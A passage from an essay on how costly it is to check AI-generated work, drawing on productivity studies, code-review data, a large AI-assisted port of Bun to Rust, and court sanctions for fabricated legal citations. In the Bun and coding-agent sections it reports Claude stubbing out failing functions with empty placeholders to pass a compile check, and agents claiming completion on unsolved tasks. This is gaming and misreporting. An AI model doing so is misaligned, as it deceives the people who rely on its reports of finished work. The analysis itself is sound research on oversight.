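A more lasting difference between the two tasks is how a person checks them. If each field comes with a cited passage, a person can check an extraction by making twelve short comparisons, while producing it by hand means reading the document. A citation helps very little with a reconciliation, because no single line of the ledger contains the answer. A person with only the printed page has to add up the transactions again, which is nearly the whole task, so r is close to one.

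A computer can do that addition almost for free. Ahuja confirmed the answers to this task with a script that summed the printed transactions. The cost of checking a reconciliation therefore depends less on the arithmetic than on whether the transactions are available in a form a program can read.

Applying a legal rule is harder to check by program. In another of the six tasks, the AI had to classify a client under European investment rules. One client's figures fell just below all the size thresholds, but the study's answer key treated them as meeting them all. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. None of the study's automatic safeguards caught the error, and Ahuja found it only by following up a result that looked implausible.

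These differences affect how many errors get through even when everyone checks sensibly. Suppose, as before, that an escaped error takes up 600 minutes and a repair takes 10. Under Lijo's break-even rule, careful checkers leave errors in at most 0.17% of the work if finding an error takes a minute on average, as it might in a cited extraction, and in up to 3.4% if it takes twenty. So two equally careful departments with equally accurate tools can differ twentyfold in the errors they pass on.

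### How much time AI saves after review

Claims that AI makes work many times faster usually leave out the time spent on review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) built a test from real work in 44 occupations and estimated the speed-up with and without review. For the 220 tasks analysed, experienced professionals reported taking 404 minutes on average to do the work. A professional took 109 minutes to grade an AI's version, which gives a checking ratio of 27%.

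OpenAI's GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, 90 times faster than the professional. Graders preferred its version to the human one 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that a professional reviews the AI's version and, unless it is better than the human one, does the task from scratch. The expected time is

M + R_T + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R_T the review time and w the share of comparisons the model wins. For GPT-5 this comes to about 360 minutes, and the speed-up falls from 90 times to 1.12 times. If the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, it is 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, reviewing one version and redoing the failures took longer than working without AI.

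It is harsh to assume that professionals would redo every version that fails to beat a human's. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing versions, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. Only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid just that share of the losing versions, the average task would take about 185 minutes, a speed-up of roughly 2.2 times.

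Lijo calculates the limits rather than choosing between such assumptions. GPT-5's speed-up is 3.56 times if failed versions take no time to fix, and 1.12 times if every one needs a full redo. If a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, even an instant and perfect model could not give a speed-up above 404/109, or about 3.7 times.

GPT-5 is a 2025 model and current ones are much better, which brings the speed-up closer to the limit of 3.7 times but doesn't change that limit. A model that won three comparisons in four would cut the average time to about 215 minutes, a speed-up of 1.9 times even with full redos. To exceed 3.7 times, someone has to review faster or leave some of the work unchecked.

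The 109-minute figure is a rough guide to how long ordinary review takes. It comes from graders who were comparing versions of a task they hadn't graded before, and a manager who knows the task may need much less time. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that they gave human work no review time, although managers often review it too. For both reasons, the calculation makes AI look slower than it would be in an office. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

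In early 2025, METR timed sixteen experienced open-source developers as they completed 246 programming tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. METR's headline result was that AI made the developers 19% slower. Lijo reproduced this figure from the public data and found that comparing total hours, another reasonable summary, gives a slowdown of 24% after correcting for the AI tasks happening to be longer, and 34% without that correction. The same data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

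AI may also have added to the time developers spent fixing their code after someone else had reviewed it. These fixes took 14.9 minutes per task when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, but the difference could be due to chance.

This trial, too, is out of date as a measure of current tools. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, by contrast, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, or 25% less by total hours. There were only nine of them, and METR warned that the choice of participants and tasks may have skewed the results, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. In Lijo's own experiment of October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote 140 company briefs like the one in the opening example without a single wrong figure. Errors in this kind of work have clearly become rarer, but a person who wants to confirm one of those briefs still has to open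 the same filings.

People can also save time by checking less, and measuring only how long they take won't reveal this. In an older experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants used GPT-4 on a problem chosen because the model handled it badly. Those who had also received an overview of prompting finished in 26 minutes, compared with 38 for consultants without AI, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate and finds that the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

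### What workers report

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but software companies paid for the best-known ones. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software that includes AI, commissioned a survey of 3,200 AI users at large companies. About 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, and Workday calculated that they lost 37% of the saved time to rework. *What's the ROI of AI?* reports that Workday defined rework as correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output, but Workday's own announcement also includes verifying. It is therefore unclear how much of the 37% is checking and how much is repair, although only repair should fall in proportion to the error rate.

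A survey by Foxit, which sells document software, was much bleaker. *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) reports that 400 executives in the United States and Britain said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. The survey's 1,000 other office workers reported a net loss of 14 minutes. Checking took up 94% of the time AI saved the executives and 106% of the time it saved the other workers.

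The gap between 37% and roughly 100% is too large for different respondents alone to explain. Foxit subtracted estimated checking time from estimated time saved, so it would have deducted checking twice for anyone who had already allowed for it when estimating the savings. People also estimate such savings poorly. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their speed-up by about 40 percentage points. Both companies have a commercial reason to publicise the burden of checking, since they market their products as a way to reduce it.

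The surveys are better evidence that checking takes up a noticeable part of the working week than of how much time it takes. That time may still be growing. Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, describes a report from Datarails, another software vendor, which found that finance teams spend more time checking AI work. Total checking time can rise even if better models make each piece quicker to check, because teams may produce more AI work.

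### Tasks ranked by the cost of checking them

Within a single task, some errors can take longer to check for than others. In Ahuja's screening task, the AI compared the names in an investor's application with a list of 36 entries that included deliberate near-misses. If it reported a match, the checker had only two names to compare, but if it reported no match, the checker had to search the list again. A missed match was also the more serious error because it could put the firm in breach of regulations. Similarly, a reader can confirm a cited claim in a summary in seconds but has to read the whole source to find out what the summary left out.

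The table ranks common tasks from cheapest to most expensive to check. Only the figure for professional documents comes from data. It is the review time that software recorded, divided by the time that professionals reported for doing the work by hand. The other rows are judgements based on what a checker has to do.

| Task | What the checker does | Checking compared with doing the task by hand |
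|---|---|---|
| Code with thorough automated tests | Runs the tests | Almost nothing, for faults that the tests cover |
| Reconciliation from digital records | Has a program add up the transactions | Almost nothing |
| Field extraction with cited passages | Compares each field with its passage | Low |
| Professional documents, such as reports and plans | Reads the document and tests it against the reference files | About 27%, from the times in Patwardhan and colleagues |
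| Summaries and name screening | Confirms what the AI reported, then searches for what it missed | Low for reported items, high for omissions |
| Reconciliation from a printed page | Adds up the transactions again | Close to 100% |
| Classification under a legal rule | Applies the rule again | Close to 100% |
| Investment advice and long-range forecasts | Judges the reasoning and waits for the outcome | High, with the result unknown for years |

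## Whether errors come to light: software

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from *experience goods*, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

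In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer model an expert who diagnoses a minor or a major problem and then sells a cheap or an expensive treatment. Two protections limit cheating. Liability makes the expert responsible for a treatment too cheap to solve the problem, and verifiability lets the customer confirm which treatment they received. With neither protection, the expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one, unless the hope of repeat business makes honesty worthwhile. Some customers stop buying because they expect this.

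If a software company promises reviewed code but skips the review, its customers can't tell the difference when the program works on the first day. The checking is a credence good, meaning that customers can't judge its quality even after using the program, though the program itself may be an experience good, which they can judge by using it.

### From hidden errors to missing checks

Customers who can't see the checking can still react to the errors it missed, if they ever find them. That leads to an argument about which checks producers will fund:

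1. A producer pays for checking only to reduce its own losses.
2. An escaped error costs the producer something only if the error comes to light and someone traces it to the producer.
3. The longer an error stays hidden, the less likely anyone is to trace it.
4. Producers will therefore fund checks for errors that surface soon, and spend little on errors that surface late or never.

The break-even rule shows how strong the effect is. Let s be the probability that an escaped error surfaces and someone traces it. If the producer then bears the whole loss c, its expected loss is s × c, and its break-even error rate becomes

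κ/(s × c − R).

With the earlier figures (5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it, 600 lost if it escapes) and errors in 5% of the work, the producer stops checking once s falls below about 18%. The publisher in the earlier example stopped checking at the same threshold because it bore too little of each loss. A producer that bears the full loss from one error in ten has the same incentive to check as one that bears a tenth of the loss from every error.

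Delay alone reduces an error's expected cost much less. If a firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, an error has to stay hidden for nearly 18 years before its expected cost falls that far. Late errors go unchecked mainly because, by the time they surface, the staff have left, the supplier has closed or newer changes have obscured the original mistake.

The first premise is too strong. Some programmers check their work out of professional pride, and some customers demand to see test results, which makes the work verifiable in practice. The third premise is weaker in software than in most work, because programmers keep their code in systems that record who submitted each line and when. But the person recorded as submitting AI-written code may never have understood it. The reviewers surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* wanted a human who would answer for such a change. Most trusted AI-written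 changes less at first and paid more attention to the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI than to the usual signs of authorship.

### How soon faults in code surface

A compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many faulty lines within seconds. An automated test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one, usually within minutes. If a fault gets past both and takes a website down, customers complain the same day.

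A security flaw can stay hidden far longer, because the program works normally until someone attacks it or looks for the flaw. Code that is hard to maintain also works, and the problem appears years later, when other people struggle to change it. Wrong requirements may never come to light, because the program meets its specification and passes every test, and the people who needed something else work around it.

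Visible failures get attention quickly. In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for some customers, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to a tracking service. Within days the company held a meeting about recent outages. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of a new approval requirement are false. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed the tool's bad advice, and that none involved AI-written code.

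The rule is therefore too uncertain to count as evidence of what firms do after outages. The dispute does show how hard it can be to trace a fault to AI, even when the outage is obvious and the company keeps detailed records. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw an earlier version of the meeting document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

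### What anyone checked in the Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript code outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes the project in unusual detail. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both have a reason to present the project well, but the account also describes the mistakes made.

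The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once. After 11 days, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Machines did most of the checking. Rust's compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused crashes in the old version, and at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors for the AI to fix. Bun's existing test suite then checked whether the new version behaved like the old one. On Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so they ran on the new one unchanged. They required almost no human time. Sumner made sure that the tests were really running, and merged the code only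 after every test had passed on six platforms.

No engineer could have read the whole change. At its fastest the AI wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A careful reader who managed 500 lines an hour, which is quick, would need more than two and a half hours to read one minute of that output, and about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read all of it. Sumner read "a lot of the code" next to the original but put much of the effort into checking the process. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change, with instructions to find faults, and Sumner checked whether they were catching real differences between the versions.

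Even so, the team later found 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and no longer did. In one case, the AI had put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust drops such checks from the version that users install, so the feature worked for developers and broke for users. In another, a leftover temporary value cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. The compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers had missed these faults. The ones Sumner describes all became noticeable eventually, as crashes, a broken page reload or a stray letter on the screen, and the team has fixed all 19.

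Hidden faults needed a different kind of check. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that the program handles memory correctly. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether anything breaks. By July, the fuzzer had run the parts of Bun that read files and code 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Fuzzing shortens the feedback delay because it can expose flaws during testing that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years until an attacker found them.

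The team had a good reason to pay for this, because Anthropic would have been among the first to suffer if the port had been bad. Its own coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June. The programmer Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code a month later, when that version had not yet had a full public release.

The project also provides a rough upper limit on the cost of automated review. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI's work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000, or roughly $24 for each of 6,778 saved changes. That covers writing the code, reviewing it twice and fixing it, so the two reviews alone would have cost less. Paying one person $100 an hour to read the million lines once would have cost about $200,000.

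Few projects are as easy to check as Bun, which already had an older version that defined correct behaviour and a huge set of tests for comparing the new version with it. Someone who asks an AI for an entirely new program has no older version to compare it with and has to write the tests too.

### How much AI-written code people still review

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can discuss before someone merges it into the shared code. Open-source projects do this in public, so researchers can see who responded.

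Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. About 61% got no review at all, and a person helped review only 16%. But much of the low review rate reflects which projects the agents worked on. In projects where the researchers could compare both kinds, a person helped review 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

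The content of people's comments differed more. On human-written changes, 94% were ordinary review remarks, a category that includes a bare "looks good to me". On the agents' changes, only 66% were ordinary review remarks, and another 26% were instructions to an AI tool. The study counted submitted changes whether or not they were merged, so some of the unreviewed ones may never have entered the code.

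People seem less wary when a colleague has used AI than when an agent works alone. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes a person made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else, while only 1.3% of changes by AI alone closed without any response. Project members probably assume the colleague checked the AI's work, but the public record can't show whether that happened.

Large AI projects look healthier, at least in their review records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares merged pull requests at 224 organisations in early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. In the later period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that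 gap vanished when each contributor counted equally. The exception was 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk with automated tools. The share of their changes that was reviewed fell from about 50% to under 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

By June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Multiplying these figures gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that reviewers write about as many comments per contributor as before, spread over almost three times as much code. Some reviewers may read closely without commenting, or leave small points to an AI reviewer.

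The best figures on review inside companies come from firms that sell tools for managing programmers. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers and compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. The median time a change spent in review rose more than fivefold, and 31% more changes went in without any review, by a person or an AI. The report doesn't give the initial share of unreviewed changes, so the 31% rise could be from 3% to 4% of changes or from 30% to 39%. The longer time in review may be mostly waiting, since reviewers also took much longer to start.

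Its most alarming number, a 243% rise in incidents per merged change, is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose 58%. If both figures described the same typical team, the number of merged changes would have fallen by more than half, yet merges per developer rose 16%. The averages probably give a lot of weight to teams that started with almost no incidents. A 58% rise in monthly incidents is still bad, and bugs per developer rose 54%, but neither figure separates the effect of AI from everything else that changed at those companies.

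When people do review AI-written code, they often find reasons to object. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* draws on 4,800 teams, and Lines's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* reports that AI-assisted changes in LinearB's benchmarks were less than half as likely to be merged as human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of human review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that human-written changes with more review activity were more likely to be merged, while agents' changes with more review activity were less likely to be. A plausible explanation is that discussion helps people improve their changes but mostly exposes problems in agents' changes. Reviewers may also be harsher on AI,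 but if even part of the difference reflects real faults, merging AI-written code without review is risky.

None of these measurements shows how many security flaws get through. Faros counts bugs and incidents only after someone notices them, so its counts miss flaws that no attacker has found. A firm could learn the true rate only by searching a random sample of changes for flaws, and a manager who watches the incident count has no reason to order such a search.

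### When the same AI writes the tests

Tests are an inexpensive way to find errors in code, but only if they are written independently of it. An AI that writes the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose it misunderstands 5 requests in every 100. A separate tester working from the customer's request might catch 4 of those 5 errors. Tests that the AI bases on its own misunderstanding will all pass and catch none.

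AI agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner told Claude to get all of Bun's components to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and gave the AI reviewers a stricter rule, and the problem stopped within hours. A result that looks finished isn't strong evidence that the task was solved, either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports on 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks, as measured by an outside check.

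An AI can game the tests for its code, so passing them doesn't prove the code is right. But gamed tests only delay the discovery of faults that users run into. If an AI fakes the tests for a shop's broken checkout page, customers still can't buy anything, and the shop finds out within the hour, so it still has a reason to pay for better tests next time. It can keep some tests hidden from the AI, or have someone else write them from the original request.

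The objection is strongest for faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. If a program lets anyone read another customer's records, and the AI's own tests never try to do so, ordinary customers may never notice. The firm then has a clean test report and no complaints, just as it would if the program were secure.

### Which software work will get paid checking

The table gives the most likely outcome for each kind of fault, forecast from the incentives above. The columns describe typical cases, not fixed categories.

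| Fault | When it surfaces | Large firm with paying customers | Small firm or amateur project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that won't compile | Seconds | Automatic checks on every change | The same, because they cost almost nothing |
| Failure in a feature people use | Minutes to weeks | Extensive tests and monitoring, with human review of risky changes | A few tests, often by the same AI, and then complaints |
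| Security flaw | When someone attacks or searches, perhaps never | Automated review, with experts where a breach would hurt the firm itself | Free or cheap tools at most |
| Code that nobody understands | Years later | Thin human review | Almost nothing |
| Wrong requirement | When the right users try it, if they do | Trials with important customers | Only what the owner happens to notice |

Large firms will probably keep requiring a review for most changes while people read less of each one. Faros recommends reserving human reviewers for high-stakes systems, security-sensitive code and services that customers use directly, and leaving some lower-risk code to AI. This is a sensible use of scarce time, and the break-even rule supports it. But managers may judge risk by past outages and so overlook flaws that haven't surfaced.

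Companies will spend more on checking software for security than for maintainability. A large company that loses customer data can face lawsuits and lost business, so s, the chance that an error surfaces and someone traces it, is well above zero. For code that nobody understands, s is close to zero. Such code can make a project take six months instead of three, but few managers will trace the delay to a change that someone approved without careful review years earlier.

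Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would make companies bear this cost sooner. Auditors would pick a piece of finished work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until someone could. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposal is for the leading AI companies, where a lack of understanding could be dangerous, and no company has tried it yet. An ordinary software firm would have to pay senior people to prepare for and attend each audit, to prevent a loss that may never appear in its accounts.

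Many small projects have no second programmer to check the code, and AI now lets people who can't read code produce working software. Compilers and automated tests catch some of their errors almost for free, and cheaper AI review could also catch some security flaws, but someone has to ask for the review and act on what it finds. Open-source projects that depend on volunteers may have skilled reviewers but no money to pay them. A club secretary who builds a booking site with AI will quickly find out if the calendar doesn't work, but may never find out if the site exposes every member's home address, and the members bear the loss.

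## Who is penalised for an error: legal work

A penalty can give people a reason to check their work even when their errors hurt someone else. A large enough fine would have made the publisher in the earlier example check its articles. Judges can fine lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. These citations waste the time of the judge and the other side, and may ruin the client's claim.

Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated the threat of a penalty as a price. In his account, people compare what they gain by breaking a rule with the expected penalty,

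p × f,

where p is the chance of getting caught and f is the size of the penalty. A one-in-ten chance of paying $10,000 has the same weight as a certain bill for $1,000, unless the person dislikes risk. To make someone bear the full cost of a harm h, the penalty has to be h/p. The harder an error is to find, the more each person caught has to pay.

Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability may fail to deter errors because the person responsible may not have the money to pay or may never face a claim. Suppose an error does $20,000 of harm and courts find half of those responsible. The penalty should be $40,000, but someone who owns only $10,000 faces an expected penalty of at most $5,000. Shavell argued that safety rules set in advance work better in such cases. Liability works better where the people involved understand the risks better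 than a regulator, and it costs less to run because courts act only after something has gone wrong.

Liability seems well suited to court filings. A named person signs each one, and the other side often pays lawyers to find faults in it. A lawyer also has a licence to practise, which the authorities can suspend even if the lawyer has no money.

Opposing lawyers do find errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy court for a motion containing invented and misquoted cases. The opposing firm had pointed them out, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), describes a mortgage dispute in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six invented cases in the other side's opening brief.

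Opponents can also get paid for finding errors. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. The sanctioned lawyer had given the opposing lawyers what the judge called the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly, so Shavell's worry about payment applies even here.

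### The record since Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out how common the problem was. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

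Most cases in the database are from the United States. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) used it to count 11 American cases from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 up to late July. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from October 12, 2026. Of the 1,492 American entries in that copy, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers.

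In Canada the share of self-represented people is higher. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) identifies 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 that flagged at least 211 fictitious cases in total. In 87 of those decisions (78%), a self-represented person had submitted the fictitious cases. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and so has a stake in the problem, but anyone can look up the decisions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October.

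The growth in new cases may have stopped. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Part of the fall could disappear, because cases often reach the database late. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves about 944 from earlier years, so roughly a quarter of those were added after the December count.

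The penalties vary widely. In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers had a dollar figure, which could include payments towards opponents' legal fees as well as fines. The median was $3,000, and the largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Vaquill also recorded a professional sanction in 116 entries, some of which had a dollar figure too. In June 2026, for example, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The highest Canadian figure is C$31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

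Many lawyers receive at most a warning for errors in their filings. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations in one brief. The judge wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

### An hour of checking against the likely penalty

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, and checking the citations in an AI-drafted brief takes an hour. Suppose also that 5% of such briefs contain a fake case, and that each of those leads to a decision like the ones in the database. The lawyer would then have a 27% chance (158 of 587) of paying something for each brief with a fake case. At the median payment of $3,000, the expected payment would be about $800 per brief with a fake case, or $40 per brief filed.

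Fines alone therefore don't justify the hour, even if courts catch every fake. The median doesn't reflect a few very large penalties, but even an average fine of $10,000 would raise the $40 only to about $135.

Professional sanctions matter much more. If a sanction costs a lawyer $50,000 in lost work, a 20% chance of being sanctioned (116 of 587) adds almost $9,900 to the expected loss per bad brief. If courts catch every error, the total is about $10,700 per bad brief, or $534 per brief filed. The hour of checking now saves more than it costs if the chance of getting caught is above 56%.

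But checks differ greatly in cost. The table assumes that each kind of error occurs in 5% of drafts and leads to the same penalties if a court writes about it.

| Check | Error it finds | Cost | Chance of getting caught above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes with an automatic citation checker | A case that doesn't exist | $25 | 5% |
| An hour opening the cited cases | A real case that doesn't support the point | $300 | 56% |
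| Five hours repeating the research | An important case that the draft missed | $1,500 | Never pays |

The hourly rate, the error rate, the checking times and the cost of a professional sanction are all assumptions. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the errors that are expensive to check for are also the ones that courts punish least. An opponent can show in a minute that a case doesn't exist. A real case cited for a point it doesn't support is harder to expose, since it passes a search of a legal database and may look relevant on a quick read, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. If a brief misses an important case, the opponent may find it and use it to win the argument, but the client bears most of that loss.

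The sanctions therefore give lawyers a strong reason to confirm that the cases they cite exist, and a much weaker one to read them. Confirming that a case exists is also getting cheaper. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, for comparing AI work with court records. If lawyers respond to these incentives, fake cases will become rare while misdescribed ones persist, and any fall in the database's count will be partly because the remaining errors are harder to notice.

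### Why the counts give no error rate

A bad filing has to pass through several stages before anyone can count it:

recorded cases = filings with an AI error × chance that someone notices × chance that the court writes about it × chance that a researcher finds the decision.

The number of recorded cases is known but the total number of bad filings isn't, so the counts are a minimum. A thousand recorded cases could come from 2,000 bad filings if half are recorded, or from 20,000 if one in twenty is. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that the record contains only people who got caught and whose court reported it. The recorded decisions are also incomplete, since 54 of the 111 Canadian ones didn't identify the fake cases they mentioned.

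Calculating an error rate also requires the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged AI text in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings known to contain material invented by AI, which makes the one-third estimate more credible than a raw detector score, but the share across all courts could be very different.

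Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". He is probably right about fake citations that courts have noticed, since American courts handle millions of cases a year. The database can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

### Why the threat of sanctions has not been enough

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes a more favourable view of sanctions, arguing that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because they stand to lose more by not checking than by checking. This could well be true of most lawyers, whose correct filings never appear in a list of failures. But the paper's evidence is that courts have sanctioned lawyers and required certificates, and it doesn't measure how much lawyers check.

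The threat was also weaker than the headlines suggest. Langham describes a crackdown, but her figures show that courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% of cases to 3%. About 60% of the cases in both years involved self-represented people, so a change in their share doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a penalty. Even so, there is no sign that the typical person caught in 2026 faced a heavier penalty than in 2025, although the largest penalties had grown.

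A threat also works only on people who know they are taking a risk. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known AI could invent material. Some thought it worked like a legal database. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of legal AI in India, surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Experience may have taught them to check, or students who check more may find more fabrications.

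Ignorance can't explain every case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents told the court that his brief contained invented quotations. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a policy on AI and had put over 200 staff through training. He had to pay $2,500 himself, while the firm escaped any penalty. In the New York mortgage dispute, too, the side that had cited six fake cases cited more after its opponents caught it, and its papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

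Lawyers' workload may explain AI errors in court filings better than their character does. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that courts or opponents attributed to AI. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices, another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

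Pfefferkorn's figures don't show that small firms are more likely to file a bad brief, because small firms and solo lawyers make up most of the American profession. There are still reasons to expect it. A solo lawyer has no colleague to review a draft, and a large firm has a reputation to protect that is worth far more than the $50,000 in the example. Many plaintiffs' lawyers also work for a share of the winnings, so an extra hour of checking earns them nothing, whereas a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for it.

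People who represent themselves already bear the loss from a bad filing, because it can lose them the case. Charlotin's database includes self-represented people who cited invented cases and then had their claims dismissed. Larger fines would add little to that incentive, and many of these people couldn't pay them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges were not imposing big fines on them. They have trouble checking AI work because they often can't afford a lawyer, may not know that AI invents cases, and may struggle to judge whether a real case supports their argument.

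### Rules that require a certificate

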